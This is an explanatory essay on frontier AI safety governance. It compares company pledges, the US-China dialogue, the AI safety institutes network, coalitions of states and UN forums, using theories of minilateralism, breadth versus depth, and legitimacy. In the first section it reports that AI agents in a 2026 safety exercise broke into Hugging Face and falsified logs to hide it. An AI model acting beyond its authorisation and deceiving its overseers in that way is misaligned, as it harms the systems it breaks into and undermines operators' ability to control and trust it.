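# Small clubs or universal forums for frontier AI safety

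## The groups in which frontier AI safety is negotiated

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text, produce computer code and operate other software on request, whereas older AI programs usually did one job, such as recognising faces. Companies that build frontier models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are called frontier developers. According to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a working paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, advanced AI is developed in a handful of countries, but governments cannot easily stop people abroad from gaining access to many of the models. Since 2023 ministers, diplomats and company executives have therefore tried to agree on common safety rules, in groups ranging from two governments to all members of the United Nations.

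Policymakers at these meetings raise concerns ranging from biased algorithms and lost jobs to nuclear instability. The catastrophic-risk priorities are narrower and focus on preventing mass harm from frontier AI, chiefly harm caused by biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI systems.

An example of the weapons risk is a terrorist group with no trained microbiologist getting workable instructions from a model for growing and spreading a pathogen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has named the spread of biological weapons capabilities to such groups as a possible subject for talks with China, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down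 a hospital. Such an attack would be large if it hit many hospitals at once.

Loss of control has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The agents ran on OpenAI models and were taking part in a safety exercise. VOA, citing Reuters, adds that they tried to conceal the break-in by falsifying logs. The incident was far from mass harm, but it counts as loss of control because the agents acted outside what their operators had authorised and then obscured the record.

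### Terms

A club, or minilateral group, is a small group of states, companies or both that chooses its own members. One example is the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. A universal forum is open to every state on equal terms. In the UN General Assembly, for example, Tuvalu and India have one vote each. Climate diplomacy uses both. The Carnegie Endowment lists the UN climate convention alongside minilateral groups such as the G20 and the Major Economies Forum on Energy and Climate. A club can adopt open accession, a rule that lets any state or company join later if it accepts the existing obligations.

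Depth is how much more an agreement makes its parties do than they would have done without it. If three countries agree on a fishing limit that their fleets never reach, the treaty has no depth, however strict its wording. Depth is hard to measure because doing so requires guessing what the parties would otherwise have done.

Reach is the share of actors able to cause the harm who are bound or influenced by an agreement. The number of signatories is a poor guide to it. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The United States was not a member at the time, and the Carnegie Endowment noted in 2024 that the country had rejoined but still not adopted the text. Much of the industry the recommendation concerned was American.

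Depth and reach can conflict. Suppose ten companies can build a model able to help with a biological weapon. If three of them sign a text that obliges each to add a month of outside testing before release, the text has depth but reaches only three of the ten. If all ten instead sign a text describing the tests they already run, it has full reach but no depth, and the danger is unchanged. The three-company text is better, though perhaps only slightly, because a terrorist needs just one careless supplier.

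Dilution is the weakening or crowding out of catastrophic-risk priorities in an agreed text or work programme. Ministers weaken a priority when they change "must test" to "should consider testing" so that a reluctant government will sign. Crowding out happens when negotiators keep the sentence on testing but add so many other subjects that officials have little time left for it. One such subject may be capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack the skills, computing power or institutions to use and govern AI, for example by training a foreign ministry's staff to test models. These countries have good reason to ask for help, so including capacity-building in a text does not by itself prove dilution.

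Legitimacy can mean that people believe a body has the right to set rules for those it affects, or that the body's claim to that right is justified. A body can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. Many governments, for example, carry out UN Security Council sanctions while disputing that five states should hold a permanent veto there.

A club benefit is an advantage that members share and can withhold from outsiders. Members of a customs union have tariff-free trade, and members of an AI club might have access to advanced chips. Free riding is enjoying the safety that others provide without contributing to it. Safety from a pandemic invites free riding because it is hard to withhold from anyone. Chips are easier to withhold, so a club that wants others to contribute to safety may try to make access to chips conditional on their doing so.

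### The groups, from narrow to wide

Companies have made pledges with governments looking on since at least July 2023, when Joe Biden's administration agreed voluntary safeguards with seven leading AI developers. The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six firms, which NDTV Profit named at the time as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super Intelligence" has been the US government's preferred phrase for artificial intelligence since an executive order of the same month. It does not refer to a separate technology.)

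The six companies accepted four layers of oversight, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company monitors its own models during training and use, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings. The companies did not choose a common auditor or testing method. They agreed to meet regularly and work out standards, but for now each company has wide freedom to decide what counts as passing the audit.

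The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they added a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. By November, Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. The G7's main text on the subject is a 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which came out of its Hiroshima Process.

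National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, formed a network in November 2024. Its ten members, listed in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their mission statement, which appears in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the members wrote that they "intend" and "plan" to cooperate on research and testing, which leaves each institute free to do less.

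In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that the members completed their first guidance on best practice in July 2026. The change of name is weak evidence that the network's focus on safety has been diluted. In November 2026 the governments and developers behind the Paris Call for AI Safety chose to draw on the network's work in tests for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons and loss of control, according to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper.

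Two recent texts come from coalitions of willing states. Six states signed the first, the Paris Call, along with companies and civil society organisations. *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (Al Bayan) lists the states as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué contained neither a timetable nor sanctions. The second text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), dates from September and has the signatures of 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. It is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it at its launch (Hindustan Times, 2026). Both coalitions accept new signatories.

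The AI summits include still more countries. Twenty-eight, including China, reached agreement at Bletchley in the United Kingdom in 2023. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union did so at Seoul in 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. In Paris in 2025, 61 states including China signed the closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined, according to tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*. New Delhi hosted the 2026 summit. The widest forum is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up for discussion among all governments. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* says that "every country has a seat at the table".

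| Group | Members | How it settles a text | Legally binding? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledges (White House Accord) | Six companies, with the US president | Each company signs for itself | No | Yes | No |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Both must agree | No treaty | Yes | Yes |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, UK, US; the EU also attends | Consensus | No | Yes | No |
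| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Voluntary cooperation | No | Yes | No |
| Coalitions of willing states | Call for Control: 20 countries and the European Commission at launch. Paris Call: six states, companies and civil society groups | Each leader or organisation decides whether to sign | No | Not a listed signatory of either; took part in the Paris Call meeting | Not a listed signatory of either |
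| AI summit series | 28 countries at Bletchley, 27 and the EU at Seoul, 61 signatories in Paris | Each state decides whether to sign the closing statement | No | Joined the Bletchley text, declined the Paris one | Joined both the Bletchley and Paris texts |
| United Nations (Global Dialogue) | Every member state | Discussion; in the General Assembly, one vote per state | No | Has a seat | Has a seat |

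None of these groups has produced a binding treaty on frontier AI. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment judged that treaties would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. Existing binding rules come from national governments and the EU. The EU's AI Act carries fines, and China has regulated generative AI since August 2023. The choice at present is therefore among voluntary texts, and small groups have no advantage over large ones in binding their members.

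The table also shows that larger groups do not necessarily have more reach. The smallest group of governments contains what Bessent called the "two AI superpowers" (TAG24). The Call for Control has ten times as many countries but includes neither of those two. Having the right members makes reach possible but does not guarantee it, since two governments can meet for years without changing what any developer does.

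A country can belong to several of these groups at once. Canada is a member of the G7, the institutes' network and the UN, and signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call. The Carnegie Endowment uses the term "regime complex" for such a collection of overlapping bodies, none of which has authority over the rest. One drawback is forum shopping, in which a government that dislikes the direction of one body turns to another. Governments also back several bodies at once for their own reasons. China holds bilateral talks with the United States, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman said in Yeni Şafak that it wants the UN to have the central role.

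### The question

Members of a small group can choose partners who share their values or have the relevant technology, and they can usually move faster than a body of 193 governments. Such a group may protect a priority that a larger one would bargain away, but the protection may have no practical effect because the states and companies that matter are outside the group. A universal body can still address mass harm. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the UN's scientific panel on AI released a brief on loss of human control in September 2026. But the panel can publish a brief without the consent of 193 governments, so getting those governments to agree on a text is a harder test of whether a universal body can keep mass harm a priority.

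The question is whether limiting membership keeps an agreement focused on catastrophic risk, or only replaces the problem of a diluted text with a loss of legitimacy and reach.

Four points need testing before anyone can say whether small clubs or universal forums are better for frontier AI safety. The most basic is whether including more states weakens the text they agree on. If 61 states can write about biological weapons and loss of control as firmly as seven can, the main reason for keeping the group small disappears. If they cannot, researchers would still have to show that the number of states was the cause, since the host and the politics of the year also shape a text.

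The narrowest groups consist of the firms that build the models, so it matters whether those firms keep the pledges they make to one another. A pledge that six developers honour could do more than a declaration by a hundred governments. But keeping the group small achieves nothing if its members drop the pledge when a competitor pulls ahead.

Clubs in climate, arms control and finance have a longer record than those in AI. That record can show whether small groups got their members to do more than they would have done anyway, and whether outsiders later joined them, ignored them or set up rivals. Because technology and politics differ from case to case, it can suggest which outcomes are more or less likely for AI but can't predict them with certainty.

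An AI club can influence countries and developers outside it if its members can make safety a condition of access to their chips or markets. In that case, a state's absence reduces the club's reach less than the table suggests. Without this or similar leverage, a developer outside the member countries can release the kind of model that members agreed to withhold.

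## The case for starting with a small group of states

The best-known argument for small groups predates frontier AI. In *Minilateralism*, a 2009 essay for the magazine *Foreign Policy*, Moisés Naím urged governments to stop seeking agreement among nearly 200 countries on climate change, trade or nuclear weapons. For each problem, he argued, they should bring together "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact". Naím called this the magic number and expected it to vary by problem. For climate change it was about 20, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases. For nuclear proliferation it was 21, enough to include the countries with nuclear weapons and several others that cared about their spread. For African poverty it was about a dozen, made up of the main donors and the sub-Saharan countries most in need.

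Naím cited a series of failures. By 2009, governments had gone 15 years without concluding a worldwide trade agreement and 14 without a major agreement on nuclear proliferation. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, had 184 ratifications, but the United States had stayed out and many members were missing their targets. These failures are good evidence that large negotiations were going badly, but poor evidence that small ones would have gone better, because Naím named no small group that had succeeded where a large one had failed. The United States, for example, might have refused the same cuts in a negotiation with only 19 other countries.

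Naím expected the countries left out to call his method "undemocratic and exclusionary". He replied that any country could join later if it accepted the rules, and that a deal among the countries that mattered most would give the others something to build on. Countries that join later could then share the benefits, but they would have no part in drafting the rules. A week after the essay appeared, Opinio Juris' *Debating "Minilateralism"* (2009), a post on an international law blog, complained that Naím and his first critics had "all but ignored" questions of law and shared norms.

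The number of states needed for frontier AI is very small by Naím's test. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent. Together they hold about 90 per cent, a larger share than Naím's 20 polluters had of emissions. Computing capacity is only a rough guide to who can build frontier models, because a skilled team can do a lot with less of it, but no third country comes close. Yet the main proposals for a small AI group all begin without China, and one also leaves out the United States.

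### Three reasons for keeping a group small

People who favour small groups do not all want them for the same reason. Robert Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change*, sorted the many proposals for climate clubs by what each club was supposed to do, and found three separate lines of reasoning. (Falkner published the paper in a journal in 2016.)

One argument for starting small is that fewer states can bargain more easily. Each government brings interests that the others must accommodate, often through a side deal, so eight governments have far less to arrange than 190. A small group can also meet in private, where ministers have less reason to perform for the press. Advocates point to the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, where two weeks of talks among all the parties failed to produce a treaty. At the end, a few leaders, including those of the United States,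 China and India, met informally and agreed on a short political statement, the Copenhagen Accord.

Falkner draws a mixed lesson from Copenhagen. The leaders managed to agree because they avoided the hardest question, how to divide the cost of cutting emissions. Negotiating in a smaller group saves time, but a government that does not want to pay can still refuse.

The early rounds of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) went better. Its 23 founding members and the countries that joined them completed five rounds of talks in 20 years and cut tariffs quickly. Falkner argues that this was because each member also stood to gain within a few years, since a country that lowered its own tariffs got better access to the others' markets. In the climate talks, the costs came long before the benefits.

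Frontier AI probably lies between trade and climate. The United States and China would each gain quickly from keeping attack tools away from criminals, because both have large computer networks to defend. A limit on training more capable models would be more like climate, because each country would immediately give up something valuable and have to trust the other to do the same.

A second argument is that a club can offer benefits reserved for its members. Members of a climate club might share clean technology or lend to one another cheaply, and cut off any member that broke the rules. Keen countries could then start without waiting for the slowest, and others would have a reason to join them. Some versions also penalize countries that stay out, such as the economist William Nordhaus's climate club, which would put a tariff on outsiders' goods. Falkner doubts that such penalties would move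 a large country. When the European Union announced that foreign airlines would have to join its emissions trading scheme, the United States, China and India fought the plan. He expects club benefits to work best among countries whose interests are already similar. But these countries would have taken some of the same steps without a club, which limits how much it can deepen their cooperation.

Falkner's last rationale concerns the standing of great powers. A very large state may ignore a body in which it counts for no more than a very small one. Large states may stay in a system they would otherwise abandon if it gives them privileges, such as the veto in the UN Security Council, and they accept special responsibilities in return. The political scientist Robyn Eckersley proposed a climate council of eight to 23 countries, drawn from the most capable, the most responsible for emissions and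 the most vulnerable. It would negotiate deals and then put them to all the parties to the UN climate convention.

Falkner sees a problem with Eckersley's council that he doesn't think anyone can fully solve. If the council includes the vulnerable countries, it will have the same disputes as the larger forum, but if it leaves them out, the rest of the world has little reason to accept its decisions. He also thinks that the great powers wanted the climate talks to let them set their own targets, which a universal body can do as easily as a small one.

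Each of these arguments implies a different membership. Easier bargaining helps most when the reluctant major powers take part, whereas club benefits suit countries that are already willing. Recognition requires the major powers and enough smaller states to represent the rest. Naím's argument therefore supports a group that includes both the United States and China, but gives much less support to a coalition of like-minded countries that excludes China. Falkner concluded that small groups were "no panacea" for climate policy. He thought them useful for dialogue among great powers and for countries that wanted to move ahead, but unlikely to persuade a reluctant major emitter.

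### Breadth against depth

An example with five imaginary states shows how a larger group can end up with a weaker agreement. Each state has a limit on how deep a commitment it will accept, where 0 means doing only what it would have done anyway. State A will accept up to 8, which might mean that outside testers must approve every frontier model before release. B will accept up to 7, C up to 6 and D up to 3. E will accept only 1, which might mean that its developers publish a summary of their own tests. The states also hold different shares of frontier capability, the ability to build the most advanced models. A has 30 per cent, B 20, C 15, D 30 and E 5.

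If all members must agree on one common obligation, the agreement can go only as deep as the least willing member's limit. Multiplying that depth by the members' share of capability gives a rough score for the safety the agreement provides. The table's last column gives the score when each member instead takes on an obligation set at its own limit.

| Members | Depth of a common obligation | Share of capability | Score with a common obligation | Score with tailored obligations |
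|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 30% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| A and B | 7 | 50% | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| A to C | 6 | 65% | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| A to D | 3 | 95% | 2.85 | 5.6 |
| A to E | 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 5.65 |

When B joins A, the common obligation falls from 8 to 7 but covers 50 per cent of capability instead of 30, and the score rises. Adding C raises it again. D brings another 30 per cent, but the other three must halve their obligation to get its signature, and the score drops from 3.9 to 2.85. Adding E cuts the remaining obligation by two-thirds and brings only 5 per cent of capability. On these numbers, the best group is A, B and C. Leaving out D is much harder to defend than leaving out E, because D has as much capability as A.

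Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, similarly warns that the United Nations' consensus process may bring negotiations on AI down to the "lowest common denominator". It notes that critics have said the same of the Global Digital Compact, a UN text on digital cooperation. This corresponds to the fall to 1.0 in the example when E has to agree. However, Chatham House presents this only as a warning and does not compare a UN text with one that a smaller group wrote on the same subject. It also credits such negotiations with signalling that governments are willing to cooperate.

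A small group can also reach a stricter policy by majority vote, as well as by consensus. Michael Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, describes an earlier model by the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom in which eleven states are ranked from most to least cooperative and the majority's choice binds all members. If all eleven are members, the sixth state gets the policy it wants because it is in the middle. If only the five most cooperative states are members, the third state gets the policy it wants, which is stricter.

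Gilligan replies that the trade-off depends on giving every member the same obligation. Treaties often vary obligations by member, as the Kyoto Protocol did with emission levels. If the five imaginary states take on tailored obligations, A contributes 8 times 0.30, or 2.4, B contributes 1.4, C and D contribute 0.9 each and E contributes 0.05. The total is 5.65, against 4.7 for a tailored agreement among A, B and C. Including D no longer reduces what the other members contribute, so there is no reason to keep it out.

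In his own model, adding a reluctant member can even lead the others to do more. Four states each emit 1 unit of pollution if left alone, and a fifth emits 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four reduces the total to 3.465, while a treaty among all five reduces it to 2.182. Roughly half of the extra reduction comes from the fifth state, which cuts its pollution from 2 to 1.34. The rest comes from the other four. They benefit from the fifth state's cut, so the state that drafts the treaty can ask more of them before they would prefer to leave.

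The model probably overstates the prospects of large treaties. In it, an agreement takes effect only if every invited state accepts, so no state can refuse to sign and free ride on the rest. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation. In his figures, the fifth state does better outside a four-state treaty than inside a five-state one, and real treaties usually take effect without every invited state joining.

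The model also leaves out commercial competition. State A may refuse to go to 8 if D's developers, bound only to 3, could then overtake its own. If A, B and C will accept no more than D does, the score for all five falls from 5.65 to 2.9. Leaving D out would worry its competitors more, because D would then have no obligation at all, so the lower score doesn't justify excluding it.

Tailoring obligations to each state also requires more negotiation. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, point out that a single agreement wastes incentives because it offers every state the same terms, however burdensome compliance is for that state. Separate bilateral deals avoid this waste, but states must negotiate each one. Five states form 10 pairs, 20 form 190, and the 193 members of the UN form 18,528. No one would negotiate all of those, but the growth in pairs suggests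 that tailored obligations are easier to arrange in a small group. Gilligan's reply therefore weakens the case for excluding reluctant states, but not Falkner's point about easier bargaining.

Letting each state write its own obligation would be easier, but a government that sets its own target can pick one it would have met anyway, in which case the agreement doesn't change what it does. Falkner saw the universal climate talks moving toward self-set targets before the 2015 Paris conference.

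GATT is a useful test because both sides cite it as support. Falkner counts its 23 founders as a small club. Gilligan objects that the founders invited countries widely and turned none away for being too protectionist, and that India, an early member, was among the most protectionist states in the world. Both descriptions are fair, so GATT is evidence that a moderate number of governments can bargain well, but not that they should begin by excluding unwilling states.

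How far AI commitments could be tailored to each country depends on the obligation. A country with frontier developers could require outside tests, while one that makes chips could track who buys them. A country with neither might only agree to report incidents. But a ban on releasing a certain kind of model is much less useful if some members may still release it. A summit declaration is also normally a single text that everybody signs.

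The scores depend above all on the assumption that partial coverage gives partial safety. Because they multiply depth by share, a club with 65 per cent of capability is assumed to provide 65 per cent of the protection. This is reasonable for some harms, such as cyberattacks. Every model that refuses to help with a cyberattack makes attacks a little rarer, and defenders can repair much of the damage from those that still happen.

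A small club may work less well against an engineered pandemic. Suppose that each of the five states has a developer whose model could help a terrorist make a dangerous pathogen, and that one careless developer is enough. Safety then depends on the least careful state. The club of A, B and C scores 0, because D and E do nothing new. All five together score 1 under a common obligation, and also under tailored obligations, because E is still the weak point. On this assumption, the weakest universal agreement in the table is better than the best club. If E's 5 per cent of frontier capability is too little to build a dangerous model, only D's absence would matter.

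The example also simplifies by treating a depth of 8 as exactly twice a depth of 4 and by assuming that members keep their word. It fixes each state's limit in advance, although governments sometimes change their minds after an accident or an election.

### Proposed coalitions for AI

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes the proposal that relies most heavily on club benefits. It calls for a coalition of democracies that would begin with governments that already share values and admit others when they were ready to meet its standards. Amodei does not name the founding members, but he hopes that the whole world would eventually join. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs.

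Members would share advanced chips and the machines for making them, and would defend one another against attacks that use AI. They would also spread AI's economic benefits, for example by aligning their rules for approving medicines so that drugs developed with AI reached patients sooner. In return, they would deny chips to adversaries, agree not to use AI for repression at home, and coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks.

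The safety rules Amodei has in mind would have real depth in most countries. Outside testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would test for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research, which could make the other three worse. Governments could block a model that failed.

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States and the European Union both joined, the coalition would hold about 80 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity despite its small size. China is the obvious gap, and Falkner's doubts about influencing large countries from outside apply directly to it. Amodei writes that even if some countries never join, the coalition would still put democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" hostile regimes. This may be a sensible aim, but it differs from preventing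 a catastrophe, and a government that expects others to contain it has less reason to cooperate on safety.

Biology is the hardest case for Amodei's coalition plan. He notes that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. A coalition that covers only part of the world protects least against this kind of harm, which is partly why *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) criticises the plan.

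The coalition's agenda is also wide. Coordinating on risk is one of six aims Amodei lists, alongside the chip supply, shared benefits, mutual defence, the rejection of repression and economic policy. Even in a small group of ten like-minded countries, officials could easily spend most of their time on chips and drones rather than risk. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers whom tighter chip controls would slow down, although this does not make the argument wrong.

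The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues would leave out both leading powers. It is for "AI bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and computing centres but are too small to keep up with the frontier alone. The blueprint does not specify which countries should join, though most of the computing centres it counts on are in the European Union. The members would build frontier models together. Each would contribute money, computing time, data or staff, and could receive rights to the models in proportion. The main benefit would be cheap access that no foreign government could cut off. Abecassis and colleagues also expect the members to have more influence in negotiations over global rules. They cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus among their precedents.

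They favor pooling because training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so several countries can share a cost that none could pay alone. They project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computing cluster used for it will cost $20.6 billion. They warn readers to treat these figures with caution.

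The resources they point to are less solid than they first appear. By their own account, American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while the EU had committed a little over €20 billion. They also report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either work in or come from countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left for American companies years ago and might not want to return. The chips would also be American, at least at first, so Washington would keep some control over a project meant to be independent of it.

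The blueprint is an indirect plan for preventing catastrophe, because its main aim is sovereignty. It addresses safety through a commitment to responsible development, which the authors expect to attract researchers and push other developers to compete on responsibility too. If the partnership succeeded, a developer that had promised to be careful would hold more of the world's frontier capability. But the partnership would not restrain existing developers, and where a single careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, it would add one more that could do so.

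A commentary written after the Paris summit puts the emphasis on a narrow agenda. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit*, from 2025, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the next host should not try to put extreme risks back on a programme that already covered economic growth, inclusion and everyday harms. A combined programme would set the people who care about each subject against one another and produce "watered down outputs" on all of them. Safety and security needed a process of their own. (RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, published the piece as the author's opinion.)

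His process would start with Britain and the United States, which had the strongest public testing bodies and most of the leading companies. The two governments would test models together before release and help developers improve their safety plans. Allied countries with advanced AI could join later, perhaps through the network of safety institutes. A state on good terms with both sides, such as Singapore, might help bring in China. Members would gain expertise and warning of dangerous capabilities, and possibly better ways to protect models from theft. They would contribute staff and effort, but he proposed no penalties or treaty at the outset.

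Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument does not strictly require a small membership, since sixty governments could meet to discuss only biological weapons. He expected a narrow subject to help mainly because the United States, whose agreement he thought essential, disliked broad regulation. But part of his account of the Paris summit counts against starting with the United States. He cites a report in *The Times* that Washington had insisted that the summit statement not mention existential risk, and such a demand would be no easier to refuse in a group of two.

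### A small group already at work

The network of AI safety institutes is the closest thing to a working example of such a group. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, the network's ten members want to develop internationally recognised ways of measuring what advanced AI can do.

In their modest first joint test, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, through three standard sets of questions covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. Singapore AISI reports that the technical staff met every week and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers, so that they could discuss how differences in method had affected the results. None of these questions measures danger, but the institutes need to get comparable scores on subjects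 like school mathematics before anyone should trust their scores on pathogens.

Later exercises came closer to the catastrophic-risk priorities. One examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, which matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language. Another tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025). Biological weapons are not among the subjects of either exercise.

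The language exercise also shows what can happen when membership brings few duties. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists nine of the ten members as participants, all except the United States, home to most of the leading developers. This is only one exercise, and the United States is still a member. One advantage of a loose group is that the others could carry on without it, but their work then had less connection with the companies that matter most.

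Members learn one another's methods and get to know the people doing the same job elsewhere. They can also meet developers, since UK AISI (2026) records that companies and civil society groups joined the members at their 2026 meeting in Seoul. In return, members are expected to contribute some staff time and be willing to share results, though even that is voluntary.

The network has not been especially quick either. It issued its first guidance on best practice 20 months after its founding, even though it has only ten members and they broadly agree on the technical subject. Developers are free to ignore the guidance, so any depth the network has is in the work of the institutes. Some of them would probably have run fewer or worse tests without the network.

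## The case for universal forums

Critics of small groups object to those that would write rules for a danger everyone faces, as Amodei's coalition of democracies would. Few would object to ten public institutes comparing test results. Some critics argue that people exposed to a catastrophe are entitled to a say in preventing it. Others argue that governments are more likely to obey rules they helped write, and that countries left outside may host developers, data centres or criminals. Critics also suspect that a club of AI-producing countries would define safety to suit its own companies and armed forces.

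These arguments call for different memberships, and accepting one does not require accepting the others. An entitlement based on exposure extends to almost every country, while the practical argument extends only to countries where something dangerous might happen. Admitting a few countries that produce no frontier AI might be enough to correct a producers' bias.

### A say for the people at risk

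Ryan's criticism of Amodei's plan, published in June 2026 by the Toda Institute, a peace research body, begins with who would be hurt. An engineered pathogen would also hurt countries outside the coalition. Many developing countries would probably suffer more than the members, because their hospitals have little room for extra patients and their power and water systems have weak defences against cyberattacks. Yet Amodei's essay mentions the developing world only once, as a recipient of benefits that the coalition might choose to share. Ryan thinks this is especially awkward for democracies, because a coalition that claims authority on the grounds that its members are democratic weakens that claim when it shuts other people out of the rule-making.

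UN Secretary-General António Guterres makes the same case more broadly. In Geneva on 6 July 2026, he argued that every nation needs a seat at the table, according to Emrys Schoemaker of the Geneva Graduate Institute. In Shanghai on 17 July, he argued that all of humanity should shape AI, rather than a handful of countries or companies. He welcomed the 20-country Call for Control that September, so he does not oppose every smaller group.

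Most countries have had little say in AI governance so far. UN advisers found that only 7 of the 193 member states had taken part in all of seven major international initiatives on AI governance, while 118 had taken part in none. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025) cites these figures and adds that most of the absent states were in the global South.

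The moral argument is a convincing reason to hear from these countries, but not to give each of their governments a vote or a veto. UN seats belong to governments, and someone living under a dictatorship may be as exposed to a pandemic as anyone else yet have no influence over how her government uses its seat. People at risk also presumably care more about avoiding the pandemic than about who prevents it. If admitting every state weakened the rules on pathogens, countries with the weakest hospitals would be among the first to suffer.

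### What gives an institution the right to rule

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for judging such claims in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They argue that a legitimate institution has the right to rule, which means that its officials are justified in making rules and penalizing disobedience. The people subject to those rules also have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they dislike a particular rule. For example, a tennis club member who agreed to the club's rules has a reason to follow a dress code she finds silly.

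They set a standard lower than full justice because people disagree so much about what justice requires. If institutions had to be fully just first, people would never agree to support any of them.

Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that an institution is legitimate only if all states consent to it. They argue that many governments abuse their own citizens, so their consent cannot give an institution moral authority, and requiring it would give tyrannies a veto. They answer the objection that universal consent protects weak states from strong ones by arguing that weak states already form the majority in multilateral institutions. Weak states also usually have more to fear from powerful states when they act outside those institutions than from their dominance within them.

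Buchanan and Keohane also don't think the consent of democracies is enough. A weak democracy can hardly refuse to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), because staying out would cost it too much. Democratic governments also tend to neglect foreigners, because they answer to their own voters. A worldwide democracy would avoid that neglect, but Buchanan and Keohane see no global public or political structure that could support one.

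Their own standard starts from the presumption that an institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it, although a few may stay out. The institution must not persist in serious injustice, such as violating basic human rights. It should deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would greatly exceed, and its conduct should broadly match its stated procedures and goals. Strength on one of these last three points can sometimes make up for weakness on another. Finally, outsiders must be able to get information about the institution and challenge its goals, performance and choice of whom to answer to.

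This standard does not require universal membership. Buchanan and Keohane write in a footnote that legitimacy does not at present require everyone affected to take part in evaluating an institution. A coalition of democracies could therefore meet the standard if it explained its rules publicly and gave foreign researchers and campaigners a real chance to contest them.

Amodei's coalition would still have some difficulty justifying itself if it began with a few rich democracies and set the terms on which India or Brazil could buy chips, because it would burden democracies that had not consented. A club that bound only its own developers would have less to justify, because it would claim no authority over anyone else.

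Openness is harder to arrange for AI than for trade, because no responsible institute would publish the exact questions that led a model to help with a pathogen. Buchanan and Keohane allow for exceptions to openness and acknowledge that negotiators are more likely to posture when they bargain in public. Falkner gave this as one reason for meeting in small private groups. A club could perhaps bargain in private and withhold dangerous details, so long as it published its decisions and the reasons for them.

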